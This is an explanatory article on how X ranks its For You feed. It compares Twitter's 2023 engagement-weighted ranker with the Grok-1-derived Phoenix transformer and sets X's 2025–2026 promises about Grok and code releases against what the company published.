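# How X uses Grok to rank users' feeds

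## How feeds are ranked, and how X did it before Grok

X is a social network that was called Twitter until 2023. Its default feed, For You, mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from accounts they don't, and a ranking system orders the posts by a score calculated for each user. In 2023, users could also switch to a second tab, Following, to see only posts from accounts they followed, newest first.

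In March 2026, X said that Grok, the AI model of its sister company xAI, would take over choosing the posts in users' feeds. The press reported this as a move away from engagement metrics. Whether that description is accurate depends on what a ranking system does, what "engagement" means within it, and which part of the ranking a language model would do.

### The four steps of a feed ranker

In 2023, people posted roughly 500 million times a day on Twitter, by the company's own count, and a single user would see only a handful of those posts. Running a large prediction model on every post each time a user visits would take far too much computation. Feed rankers therefore use simpler methods to select a smaller set of posts, then run the large model only on those.

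Feed-ranking systems begin by fetching candidates, the posts a user might be shown. Twitter's system tried to pull the best 1,500 from a pool of hundreds of millions. Posts from followed accounts (in-network posts) are easy to find, because the system has a list of those accounts. Finding posts from strangers (out-of-network posts) takes more guesswork, such as searching for what people with similar tastes have liked. On average, Twitter's finished feed was half in-network and half out-of-network posts.

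Next, a model estimates the probability that the user will like each candidate post, reply to it, repost it, click on it or ask to see fewer posts like it. Two people who open the app at the same moment get different estimates for the same post.

The system then adds these estimates into one score:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Each P is the predicted probability of an action, and each w is a ranking weight that sets how much that action counts. Unwelcome actions, such as complaints, have negative weights, which lower the score.

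In the last stage, the system filters and arranges the posts. It drops posts from blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen, and it applies heuristics, which are ranking rules that engineers write by hand. A typical heuristic lowers the scores of posts by an author who already has several in the feed. The system then adds advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow. Some filters run before scoring, so the system doesn't have to score posts that cannot appear. Twitter's version of the whole sequence ran about 5 billion times a day and took under 1.5 seconds on average, though each run used 220 seconds of processor time across many machines.

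Twitter divided the process into three stages. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), two researchers at the University of St. Gallen who audited X's code, divide it into four, treating prediction and addition as one stage and filtering and the final mixing as separate stages. Prediction and addition are worth separating because a model learns its predictions from data, whereas people at the company choose the ranking weights, which determine how much a reply counts relative to a like.

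### Three things that "engagement" can mean

Engagement is the industry's word for whatever a user does with a post, and it enters a ranking system in three places.

A post's engagement count is the number of likes, replies and reposts it already has, which is the same for every user. Predicted engagement is the model's estimate of what one user will do with the post, so it differs from person to person. The model learned to make these predictions from past behaviour, the record of who liked, answered or ignored which posts.

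A feed that ranks by predicted engagement can place a less popular post above a more popular one, because it predicts how each user will respond. If a user has scrolled past football for years, the feed may rank a friend's post with three likes above a football post with 40,000.

Counts still matter, because they help the model predict. X's help page on how it orders replies, *Conversations Recommendations*, lists the likes a post has received among the most predictive inputs. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, found that the main feed's model also relies on counts. When a post is new, the model has to use its author, its text, the author's network and any early reactions. As more reactions come in, they come to outweigh everything else. A ranker with no rule about popularity can therefore still favour posts that did well in their first few minutes.

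A platform could therefore hide the like count from its model and still rank by engagement, because the model would still sort posts by how likely the user is to react, which it learned from earlier reactions. Training on reactions also creates a feedback loop, since people can only like what the feed shows them, and their likes become the next round of training data. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that outsiders cannot work out the effects of this loop by reading code, and that understanding them takes extensive research and experiments.

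### The system Twitter published in 2023

On 31 March 2023 Twitter published much of its recommendation code. Narayanan judged it a standard engagement prediction system, like those most large platforms use. The system stood out for its number of parts. X later described the same code as having seventeen shared components and nine more for the For You feed alone. Bekavac and Mayer report that by 2025 the repository had grown to about 615,000 lines across dozens of services.

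Many of those parts produced features, which are pieces of information about a post, its author or the viewer that engineers chose to compute and feed to a model. Real Graph estimated how likely two users were to interact. SimClusters sorted users into 145,000 communities around influential accounts, from small circles of friends to news audiences of hundreds of millions, and recomputed the communities every three weeks. TweepCred gave each account a reputation score using a method that Google made famous for ranking web pages, in which an account scores high if other high-scoring accounts follow it.

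Simple statistical models made the first selection. Twitter acknowledged that it had last trained the one for in-network posts several years earlier. The selected posts then went to a neural network that engineers called the heavy ranker, which had about 48 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It used thousands of features to calculate ten probabilities for each post. Twitter trained it continuously on users' interactions to optimize for positive engagement, such as likes, retweets and replies.

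The ranking weights attracted the most attention. Platforms adjust such weights often and store them separately from the code, so Twitter had to publish them in their own file. Narayanan knew of no major social network that had released its engagement formula before. The values below come from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*; the last column is calculated by division.

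| Predicted action | Weight | Compared with a like |
|---|---|---|
| User watches at least half of a video | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| User likes the post | 0.5 | 1 |
| User retweets the post | 1.0 | 2 |
| User clicks through to a profile | 12.0 | 24 |
| User replies | 13.5 | 27 |
| User replies and the author engages with the reply | 75.0 | 150 |

The ranker multiplied these weights by the predicted probability of each action, not by the number of likes or replies a post already had. The weight for a reply, 27 times that for a like, therefore applied to the chance that the next viewer would reply. The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page that explains the formula, gives an invented example in which a user has a 20% chance of liking a post, a 10% chance of retweeting it, a 5% chance of replying, and a 1% chance of writing a reply that the author then engages with. The like and the retweet each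 add 0.10 to the score, the reply adds 0.675, and the exchange with the author adds 0.75. The like makes up about 6% of the total from these four actions, although it is the most probable. These weights favoured posts that start conversations, and the ranker could tell a friendly exchange from a quarrel only through the complaints it also predicted. Narayanan noted that negative feedback also carried a heavy weight, and considered this good for users because they could improve their feeds by marking what they did not want.

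In the first days after Twitter published the file, Messing read it as making a reply worth 27 retweets, which would be 54 likes. The weights in the table make a reply worth half that. The most likely explanation is that Twitter cut the reply weight, since it had changed the file once by the time Narayanan wrote about it.

Outside readers also mistook one step of the system for another. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), a blog post from that week, quoted a claim that each like brought a 30-fold boost, each retweet a 20-fold boost and each reply almost nothing, the reverse of the real order. Messing traced such claims to settings in a search tool that only helped fetch candidates. The post also quoted another reader who had found labels for tweets by Elon Musk, Democrats and Republicans, and took them as evidence of special treatment. According to Messing, the labels fed statistics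 that engineers used to compare new versions of the product. They did not boost tweets, although he thought the statistics could still influence which changes the company shipped.

One real boost in the code was for authors who paid for the Twitter Blue subscription. It multiplied their scores by four for viewers who followed them and by two for everyone else. Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the audience. A doubled score may lift a post from tenth place to first for one user and change nothing for another, and only the company could measure the total effect on audience size. Bekavac and Mayer found that in the 2025 version of the code, these multipliers were gone or sat in parts that no longer ran.

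The release left out the trained models and the data behind them, which Twitter could not publish without exposing users' private activity, so nobody outside the company could run the ranker on a real post. Outsiders could see from the published weights which reactions the company wanted, but not which posts would get them.

### Grok, xAI and the ownership of X

Grok is the name of both a family of large language models and the chatbot that xAI built on them. On 17 March 2024, xAI released an early model in the family, Grok-1, for anyone to use (*Open Release of Grok-1*, 2024). It had 314 billion parameters, about a quarter of them active at any one step. xAI had finished training it on a large amount of text in October 2023, without adapting it to conversation or any other task.

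X and xAI were separate companies, both controlled by Elon Musk, until xAI bought X in March 2025 in an all-stock deal that Fortune (2026) put at $33 billion. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, then acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors ahead of its stock market listing that June. In it, SpaceX groups Grok, X and its AI computing in a single business segment, and describes X as a "foundational distribution and data engine for the AI ecosystem".

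The names have since changed again. In July 2026, xAI announced that it would go by SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). Hutchinson (2026), in *SpaceX rebrands as SpaceXAI*, used the new name for the whole combined company. Most documents about the feed are older and use "xAI".

### A model's design and a trained model

xAI released two things when it published Grok-1: the architecture and the weights. (Weights in this sense are the model's parameters, and have nothing to do with the ranking weights in a feed's score.) The architecture is a plan. It fixes how many layers the network has and what each layer does with the numbers that pass through it, and by itself it can do nothing useful. Training fills in the parameters. Everything Grok-1 knows about language sits in those 314 billion numbers, because xAI set them by training on text.

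Grok-1 is a transformer, the design behind modern language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of items and relates them to one another. The items can be pieces of words, but they can also be a user's past actions, such as likes, skips and replies. An engineer can train this design from scratch on records of those actions, which produces a model that predicts likes without being trained on any text.

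X's description of its current ranking model, Phoenix, fits this second use. In the notes to its published code, X (2026) states that the transformer implementation is "ported from the Grok-1 open source release" and adapted for recommendation. X does not mention Grok-1's trained parameters there. The model's documentation, *Phoenix*, adds that the inputs are custom. X usually calls the result a "Grok-based transformer", which is a fair description of where the code came from but very easy to misread as meaning that the chatbot picks the posts. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, complained in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the Grok model's role in ranking remained unclear even though Grok-1's code was public.

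The two arrangements would treat a post differently if it made a false medical claim that many users enjoyed and shared. A model that has learned only from users' actions would predict more sharing and rank the post high. A language model that reads the text could recognise the claim as false before anyone reacted to it, but this would affect the ranking only if the model had been instructed to look for false claims and its answer was used in the ranking. It would also introduce its own errors and leanings. An auditor would need to see the language model's instructions and label definitions, but for the action model would mainly need the training data and ranking weights.

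Borrowing a design may also change less than it seems to. Narayanan pointed out in 2023 that models with different algorithms trained on the same data generally behave much more alike than models with the same algorithm trained on different data. If Phoenix learns from the same kind of likes and replies as the heavy ranker did, a better architecture should make its predictions more accurate without changing what it predicts. X does use Grok language models in a separate system, Grox, to read posts and attach labels such as spam or topic.

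## What X announced and what followed

Plans to have Grok run X's feed date from 2025, when xAI bought X. The Information reported that layoffs at X reflected Musk's wish to replace as much of its engineering as possible with Grok, including the recommendation algorithm and the ad-targeting system. Two people with direct knowledge of the layoffs said he had put twin brothers from xAI, Dima and Ievgin Soboliev, in charge of the transition.

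### The plans of autumn 2025

Musk announced in September 2025 that the algorithm would be "purely AI" by November and that X would publish its code about every two weeks, the trade site Social Media Today reported. Tubefilter (2025) complained that nobody had explained how the new algorithm would differ from the machine learning that most feeds already used. The complaint was reasonable, because Twitter's heavy ranker had been a neural network since at least 2023.

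Musk set a more specific target in a post that The Hans India's *Elon Musk says X to scrap heuristic* dates to 17 October. Social Media Today quoted him as writing that X was "aiming for deletion of all heuristics within 4 to 6 weeks" and that Grok would "literally read every post and watch every video" to match users with things they would find interesting. He put the volume at more than 100 million items a day, or over 1,100 a second. That is far below the 500 million daily posts Twitter counted in 2023, but close to the 100 million original posts it reported that year.

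Musk had promised in one post that X would replace its hand-written rules and run a language model over every post and video. X could do either without the other. It could replace the rules with a model trained only on likes and replies, which would not use the content of posts, or it could run the language model and keep all the old rules.

Between 14 and 28 November, four to six weeks after 17 October, X changed the Following feed, which had shown posts in chronological order. MEXC's *X rolls out major AI update* (2025), dated 27 November, described Grok ranking those posts by their estimated relevance to each user. The rollout began after Musk asked people to refresh their apps. He said they could still choose "unfiltered chronological".

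Social Media Today explained that the new order depended on a user's past interactions, the topics they engaged with and signals from the accounts they followed. X expected people who followed fewer than 200 accounts to notice less of a difference. The latest version of the app turned on the new order for everyone and started opening on For You, even if the user had last closed it on Following. Users could still see the chronological feed, but they now had to look for it.

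Musk credited this ranking to Grok but did not say whether he meant a language model that reads posts or a ranking model with Grok's design. The signals that Social Media Today listed are mostly records of behaviour, which suggests he meant the ranking model. According to Social Media Today, Musk later said that the main algorithm had also been "purely AI" since November. By that account, X met its September target, but X's own documentation shows that it missed the stricter October target.

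### Code every four weeks

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish the new algorithm within seven days, including all the code that decides which ordinary posts and advertisements users see. He said X would repeat this every four weeks, with notes for developers on what had changed. PPC Land (2026) dated the release to 20 January, three days late.

X took longer to release advertising code. Its notes to the May update include an advertising module in the list of new components, so the January release can't have contained it. The module controls where an advertisement goes in the feed and which posts may appear next to it, which is a narrower job than deciding which advertisements to recommend.

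After the 20 January release, a four-week schedule made further releases due on 17 February, 17 March, 14 April and 12 May. X published its next major update on 15 May, 115 days after the January release. Glitchwire's *X Open-Sources Its Algorithm Again* (2026) credited the January release with fulfilling the four-week promise, but X had promised continuing releases, not just one. Anyone studying the code to learn how X changed the feed in March or April had only the January version to read.

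### The March announcement

On Thursday 19 March 2026, Musk announced a major update for the following week. X would release the complete code at the same time, according to Basenor's *X Recommendation Algorithm Gets Major Update* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog for Tesla owners.

The better-known statement came from Nikita Bier, X's head of product. "The full power of Grok on the algorithm launches next week," he wrote, calling it "the most important change we've done on X". The Technology Express' *X to Roll Out Grok AI Recommendation Algorithm Next Week* quotes both sentences and says he posted them on a Thursday, but doesn't give the date. It was probably 26 March, because Smith (2026) wrote that day, in *Elon Musk's X to Integrate Grok AI into Core Recommendation Algorithm*, that the change was still a week away. That would put the launch in the week of 30 March, a week later than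 Musk had announced. If Bier instead posted on 19 March, alongside Musk, both men meant the same week.

Bier did not mention engagement in either sentence, but two outlets reported that X was moving away from it. The Technology Express wrote that X was giving up "traditional engagement-based ranking signals", including likes and reposts, and would rely entirely on AI analysis of content. AIgazine described the new system as replacing "traditional engagement metrics", and cited an account called X Freeze as its source for Bier's remarks. Neither outlet attributed the claim about engagement to X.

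Later in the same article, The Technology Express also cited X's January documentation, which contradicts its reading that the ranker has moved away from likes and replies. In that documentation, X said the system "relies entirely" on a transformer that learns from users' engagement, such as likes and replies, which posts matter to them.

Smith's article expanded the claim in another way. It described X putting the Grok chatbot into the core algorithm, and presented this as a large test of whether a language model can work out what users want. Bier had said "Grok", which is also X's name for a ranking model built on Grok-1's design. The article is labeled as AI-generated and drew on reports in two Indian outlets, so it is weak evidence of what X planned.

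### What launched in April

X launched Custom Timelines on 21 April. Bier called it "one of our biggest changes" in a post reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *New Custom Timelines feature introduced on X (formerly Twitter)* (2026). Users could pin a topic to their home tab from a list of more than 75, such as photography, cryptocurrency or sports. Bier said the feature combined Grok's understanding of every post with the algorithm's personalization, and worked better for topics a user already engaged with.

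MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* (2026) reported that early access to Custom Timelines went only to Premium subscribers on iPhones and iPads, with Android to follow. X also began letting people snooze a topic in For You, such as politics or sport, to see less of it for a while. Social Media Today described Custom Timelines as very similar to the swipeable topic feeds Twitter tried in 2019.

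Custom Timelines used Grok to choose posts for a set of extra feeds, which paying users had to add one at a time. It was not the change to the algorithm that Bier had promised in March, and how X ordered the default feed that everyone else saw remained unclear. Snoozing did affect For You, but only for people who used it.

It is unclear from the published code whether the ranking of For You itself changed in the week of 30 March. In the notes to its May release, X dated only the 15 May update. It described what it had added to the public repository, but did not say when each part had started running in the app.

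X broke at least one of its March promises. If the new ranking went live on schedule, X released the code about six weeks later, despite saying it would publish both together. If the ranking went live with the code on 15 May, it was about six weeks late.

### From the June overhaul to the autumn releases

By late June, Musk was calling for the algorithm to change again. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had written in a since-deleted post that X felt more aggressive and more like Reddit than ever, and that the algorithm encouraged this. Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026) reported that Musk responded by saying X needed to overhaul the algorithm. Bier agreed that it needed rethinking and showed a prototype in which users type what they want to see more of. Three months earlier, Bier had announced a change as the most important in X's history.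 Either that change had not fully rolled out by June, or it had not fixed the problems Karpathy described.

On 15 July Musk widened the promise about code. He said that X would open its entire codebase after finishing a review for security flaws, and that it would invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matched the published code (TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026)). The outside check matters more for anyone studying the feed, because without it a reader can learn what the published code would do but has to trust X that the app runs it.

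X released more code on Thursday 13 August, including the ranking weights. The release made the public code roughly 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, said people would be "fairly shocked" at what the company was releasing. He said that outsiders could run some of the systems, including the ranker, and that X's engineers would consider changes the public proposed.

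The release included a tool that let users check whether X had limited their posts. Bell (2026), in *X is testing a tool*, linked it to complaints about "shadowbanning", the practice of quietly reducing how many people see someone's posts. Users who had posted at least ten times in the past month could download a file showing any labels X had applied to their account or posts. Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, also covered the tool as part of the code update. The release went well beyond the one in May, but it covered only the feed's ranking and filtering, whereas Musk had promised all of X's software.

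X then began to publish changes often. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude, counted four changes to a single ranking weight between August and early December. The early December release changed 211 files and added about 15,000 lines. From late September onward, the changes he dated were less than four weeks apart, which roughly matched the schedule X had set in January and missed in the spring. In October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* covered another change to the feed.

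X's frequent code releases do not fully show how the running service works. Mick found the code for a new rule in the December release, along with X's description of its effect, but the final switch needed to turn it on was not public. He thought the rule was probably active but said he could not confirm it.

The table compares the main promises with what X delivered. The four-week dates are counted from the January release, and the March dates are based on the more likely date of Bier's post.

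| Promise | Date due | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| "Purely AI" algorithm (Musk, September 2025) | November 2025 | Musk later said X had done this in November |
| New code every two weeks or so (Musk, September 2025) | From October 2025 | First code for the new system on 20 January 2026 |
| Delete all heuristics (Musk, 17 October 2025) | 14–28 November 2025 | Only "most" gone in X's notes of 15 May 2026 |
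| Grok reads every post and watches every video (Musk, 17 October 2025) | No separate date | Code for reading and labelling posts on 15 May 2026; coverage unclear |
| Publish the algorithm, including code for advertisements (Musk, 10 January 2026) | 17 January 2026 | 20 January; module for placing advertisements on 15 May |
| Repeat the release every four weeks (Musk, 10 January 2026) | 17 February 2026, then every four weeks | Next major update on 15 May; frequent changes from the autumn |
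| Major update, with code at the same moment (Musk, 19 March 2026) | Week of 23 March 2026 | Launch date unclear; code on 15 May |
| "Full power of Grok" on the algorithm (Bier, probably 26 March 2026) | Week of 30 March 2026 | Custom Timelines on 21 April; date of any change to For You unclear |
| Entire codebase, with outside checks (Musk, 15 July 2026) | After a security review | Much larger release of feed code on 13 August |

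### Four claims inside the March announcement

"The full power of Grok" is too vague to test, but together with Musk's earlier promises and the press coverage, it amounts to four independent claims: a model with Grok's design ranks posts, a Grok language model reads them, ranking no longer uses heuristics, and ranking no longer uses engagement.

X had already said in its January documentation that it "ranks everything using a Grok-based transformer model", so whatever Bier announced in March was not the first use of this design. Readers can check X's claim against the published code by looking at the ranking model's inputs and predictions.

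A separate claim is that a Grok language model reads posts. Musk said this covered every post and every video, and Bier repeated the part about every post when he launched Custom Timelines. Testing the claim for the default feed, For You, requires establishing how many posts the model reads and tracing whether its output changes a post's position there. A model could label every post on X without affecting the order of For You if the labels were used only to sort posts into topic feeds.

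X itself has contradicted the claim that all heuristics are gone. In its notes of 15 May, about 24 weeks after Musk's deadline, X wrote that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Features are a model's inputs, so only the words "most heuristics" concern Musk's promise. Among the surviving rules, one lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and another adjusts the scores of posts from strangers. By the autumn X was also adding rules, including one Mick described that shows new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers to strangers as a trial.

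The claim that engagement is gone has the least support, since it rests on the press's wording and X's documentation contradicts it. X describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements, calculated from a history of what the user "liked, replied to, shared". So the model still predicts engagement and learns from it. The press's claim could be true only of engagement counts, the likes and reposts a post has already collected. In May X added a component that looks up those counts for each candidate post, although this does not prove that the ranking model uses them.

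## The published code: how the Grok-based model scores a post

X publishes the code for its ranking model in a repository called x-algorithm, so the claim that a model with Grok's design ranks the feed is the easiest to check. The January and May releases contained example code for Phoenix, the model that finds and ranks posts. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in August X added the code it uses to train and run Phoenix in the live service. X's documentation describes the May version in the most detail.

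### From a request to a list of candidates

When a user opens For You, the app sends a request to Home Mixer, the service that assembles the feed. Home Mixer first loads information about the user, mainly the accounts they follow and the posts they recently liked, replied to or shared. The code X published in May also loads the user's IP address, the topics they follow, the posts the feed has already served them, and a Bloom filter of posts they have seen. A Bloom filter takes much less memory than a full list. It never misses a post it has recorded, but it sometimes matches one it hasn't, so the feed can drop a few posts the user never saw.

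Home Mixer then requests candidates from several sources at the same time. Thunder supplies the in-network posts. It holds recent posts from all users in memory and updates this collection as people publish and delete posts. For each user, it keeps one list of original posts, one of replies and reposts, and one of videos, and it discards posts older than a set limit. Because Thunder doesn't query an outside database, a lookup takes less than a millisecond.

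Phoenix supplies most kinds of out-of-network posts. Machine Learning At Scale noted that by May Phoenix had two more retrieval services, one for topics and one labelled MoE. MoE usually stands for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a network runs on each input. According to Antipov, the August code also uses SimClusters, the system from Twitter's 2023 release that sorts users into communities. So at least one large part of the old recommender still helps choose which out-of-network posts Phoenix ranks.

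Next, Home Mixer fetches each candidate's text, media, author and other details, and removes posts the user shouldn't get, such as duplicates, the user's own posts, posts with words the user has muted, and paid posts from authors they don't subscribe to. Readers of the code disagree about how old a post can be. *x-algo*, a post-writing toolkit based on the May code, gives a window of about 80 hours, while Antipov gives 48 hours for August. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, another reading of the August code, reports different limits for different sources and describes a single 48-hour cutoff as too broad. These different limits may explain why the numbers differ.

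Phoenix predicts what the user will do with each remaining candidate, and Home Mixer combines the predictions into a score. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the system typically starts with a few thousand candidates per request, keeps the 50 with the highest scores and shows 35. Some safety checks run only after the ranking, so the 15 extra posts can replace any that are removed for spam or violence. Home Mixer also keeps only the highest-scoring branch of a conversation, so that the same thread doesn't appear several times.

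### How Phoenix finds posts from strangers

Phoenix chooses candidate posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by running a search that takes little computing power. Engineers call it a two-tower model because it has one network for users and another for posts. The user network turns a person's history into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. The post network gives each post a position on the same map. Training moves users closer to the kinds of posts they engage with.

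To compare a user with a post, Phoenix takes the dot product of their vectors. It multiplies the first number in one by the first number in the other, does the same for every other pair, and adds up the results:

similarity = u · p = u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + … + u_D p_D

Here u is the user's vector, p is the post's, and D is how many numbers each contains. Phoenix scales every vector to a length of 1, so the result always falls between −1 and 1, and a higher value means that the two point in more similar directions. In an invented case with only two dimensions, a user has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and the search has three posts to compare:

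| Post | Vector | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| B | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.0 | 0.80 |
| C | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.00 |

If the search had room for two posts, it would pass A and B to the ranking model and leave out C. A real vector has many more dimensions. Its numbers come from training, and nobody at X assigns the dimensions meanings such as "football" or "politics", so it's often hard to say what any one number stands for.

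This arrangement is fast because the two networks work separately. X can calculate the vectors for posts in advance, so each request needs only one new vector, for the user. An approximate search can also skip most of the comparisons, though it may miss a few good matches. *Phoenix*, the model's documentation, says in its text that this step cuts millions of posts to hundreds, but its diagram shows thousands. *04 Ranking Model*, a set of lecture notes on the code, puts the number at about 1,000.

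*A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that the model builds a user's vector by combining their recent actions with a learned representation of that user. Someone who suddenly starts liking gardening posts should get more gardening candidates, but their older habits can still affect the search.

The search has a large effect on what people see, because a stranger's post that no source retrieves never gets a score. But the search is crude, because it compresses everything about a user into one vector before comparing it with a post. Unlike the ranking model, it can't relate a particular past like to a particular candidate.

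### What goes into the ranking model

Phoenix's ranking transformer takes in a sequence made up of the user, the user's past actions and the candidate posts, in that order. According to *Phoenix*, each past action combines the post, its author, what the user did and the "product surface", meaning the part of the app where it happened. Each candidate has a post, an author and a surface, but no action, because the model has to predict the action.

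The small model that X released in May has 192 input positions, with one for the user, 127 for past actions and 64 for candidates. A past-action position might record that the user liked a certain post by a certain author and spent time on it in the home feed. The model gets the post and the author as ID numbers, which mean nothing by themselves, so it has to turn each ID into an embedding, a vector it can calculate with.

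Phoenix uses hash functions to assign every user, author and post to a row in a table. A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns any ID into a row number, so a table of limited size can cover every ID, including new ones. Giving each ID its own row would be simpler, but X has far too many IDs for that, and people publish new posts every second. The small model has a million rows each for users, posts and authors.

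The drawback is that different IDs land on the same row. If a table had a million rows for 500 million users, about 500 users would share each row, and the model couldn't use that row to tell them apart. *02 Hash Embeddings*, from the same lecture notes, explains that using several hash functions solves most of this problem. Phoenix uses two for each ID, so it looks up two rows, joins them end to end, and uses a learned calculation to turn the result into one vector.

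Two users now look identical only if they share both rows. If the functions spread IDs evenly and independently, any two users have a one in a million chance of sharing each row, and so a one in a trillion chance of sharing both. Among 500 million users, about one in 2,000 would share both rows with someone else. Each individual row is still shared by many users, so its values are a compromise between all the IDs assigned to it.

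This design makes new posts hard to judge. A new post's ID maps to rows trained on older, unrelated posts, so its vector carries almost no information about it until people react and X trains the model on their reactions. The author's vector is much more informative, because the author usually has a track record. *x-algo* concluded from this that an author's main asset is who engages with them. If two people post the same joke at the same moment, the model could score their posts very differently for the same viewer.

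Phoenix has far fewer kinds of input than Twitter's heavy ranker, which used thousands of features that engineers had designed. X says it eliminated every hand-engineered feature, which is consistent with the inputs in the model's documentation but less consistent with the rest of the system. Machine Learning At Scale found that by May Home Mixer was calculating a Jaccard score for mutual follows. A Jaccard score measures how much two groups overlap by dividing the number of members they share by the number of different members across both groups. Engineers chose that measure by hand, even if they don't feed it to Phoenix.

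Home Mixer began looking up posts' engagement counts in May, but the documentation doesn't list the number of likes or reposts among the ranking model's inputs. Popularity can still affect a post's score indirectly, because the embedding of a widely liked post reflects the reactions the model has trained on.

### Why candidates don't affect each other's predictions

A transformer works by letting the items in its sequence exchange information, a process called attention. In each layer, the model updates an item's vector by mixing in the vectors of other items. In the standard form of attention, the share that item i takes from item j is:

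share = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

The model calculates the vectors q and k from the items, and d is the number of entries in each vector. A closer match between qᵢ and kⱼ gives item j a larger share. The denominator sums over all the items that item i may draw on, so the shares add up to 1.

In Phoenix, an attention mask sets which items each item can draw on. The user and the past actions can all draw on one another. A candidate can draw on the user, the past actions and itself, but not on any other candidate, a restriction X calls candidate isolation. If the candidates include a basketball post and a hockey post, the model can compare the basketball post with every basketball post the user has liked, but the hockey post has no effect on the basketball post's score.

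Isolation matters because the model scores posts in batches. The small model takes 64 candidates at a time, so X's demonstration, which ranks 200, needs four batches. The mask ensures that a post gets the same prediction in any batch, so scores can be compared fairly across batches. Without it, a post could get a higher prediction in a batch of weak posts than in a batch of strong ones.

X says that this makes scores "consistent and cacheable", so the system can save and reuse them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes how the August code does this. After a full request, Home Mixer saves up to 750 candidates with positive scores for 180 seconds. If the user refreshes the feed in that time and at least 500 saved candidates are available, Home Mixer uses them and skips the normal search and the Phoenix model. A refresh can therefore bring up much the same posts, and a like from a minute ago may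 not affect the ranking until the saved scores expire.

The disadvantage is that Phoenix can't account for repetition. If ten candidate posts report the same goal, it predicts the user's reaction to each one as if the other nine weren't there, although most people would lose interest after two or three. After the model runs, separate steps lower the scores of repeated authors and spread out similar posts, so a post's final position still depends on the other candidates.

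### A separate prediction for each action

Phoenix doesn't produce a single rating of how good or relevant a post is. After the last layer, it turns each candidate's vector into one number, z, for every action it predicts. A standard formula converts such a number into a probability:

P(action) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A z of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a z of −3 gives about 4.7%. The probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, because a user can like a post, reply to it and follow its author, or do none of these. A few predictions are amounts instead of probabilities, such as how many seconds the user will spend on the post. With 64 candidates and 19 kinds of action, the small model produces 1,216 numbers in one pass.

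Twitter's heavy ranker predicted ten actions in 2023. The list has grown since then, but people who read the code count it in different ways:

| Version of the code | Number | What the number covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 19 | 18 kinds of action and one continuous measure | cloudai-x |
| May 2026 | 19 | Action types in the small model | *Phoenix* |
| August 2026 | About 60 | Predictions for each post | *A Like Is Worth 0.5* |
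| Early December 2026 | 31 | Scores in the ranking formula | Mick |

The January count comes from cloudai-x's *X Algorithm Engagement Signals*, a guide to the code. That guide already listed several kinds of sharing separately, including sending a post in a direct message and copying its link. X's main notes for May list only 15 actions, but the configuration in *Phoenix* has 19, and *x-algo* also reports 19. There is no sign that the list grew between January and May.

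The list had grown by August, though it's unclear by how much. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counted about 60 predictions and said that each has its own weight, while Mick counted 31 scores in the formula in December. X may have removed some in between, but more likely the two counted different things, since a model can make predictions that the formula never uses. Both readers used AI to help them read the code. The safest conclusion is that the list now has well over 19 entries.

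A longer list lets X distinguish between similar reactions, such as opening a post and leaving at once, or opening it and staying to read the replies. The model also predicts negative reactions. *x-algo* found five in the May code: marking a post as not interesting, muting the author, blocking the author, reporting the post, and scrolling past without stopping.

Not everything on the list affects the feed. In the December code, Mick found a new prediction of whether a user will finish a video longer than 30 seconds, but its ranking weight was zero, so it couldn't change a post's score. X can add a prediction this way, compare it with what users do, and decide later whether to count it in the score.

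### The small model X released in May

The January release had the code for Phoenix but no trained model, so readers could study the design but couldn't use it to make meaningful predictions. In May, X added a small trained version in an archive of about 3 gigabytes, along with a program that runs retrieval and then ranking.

The demonstration comes with about 537,000 sports posts from a six-hour period. Its example user has liked and spent time on only three posts, one each about American football, basketball and ice hockey. The program searches the collection for the 200 closest matches, ranks them, and prints the estimated probability that this user will like, reply to or repost each one, spend time on it, or watch its video. Anyone can replace the three posts with others and see how the ranking changes.

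X's two descriptions of this model don't agree:

| | Main notes | *Phoenix* documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each embedding | 256 | 128 |
| Attention heads | 4 | 4 |
| Transformer layers | 2 | 4 |

The file sizes suggest that the figures in the Phoenix documentation, which include 128 numbers per row, are more likely to be right. *Phoenix* lists the ranking model's embedding tables at 1.4 gigabytes. Three tables with a million rows each and 128 numbers per row hold 384 million numbers. At the usual four bytes per number, they take up about 1.5 billion bytes, which many computers display as 1.4 gigabytes. Tables with 256 numbers per row would need twice as much space, unless X stored the numbers at half the usual precision.

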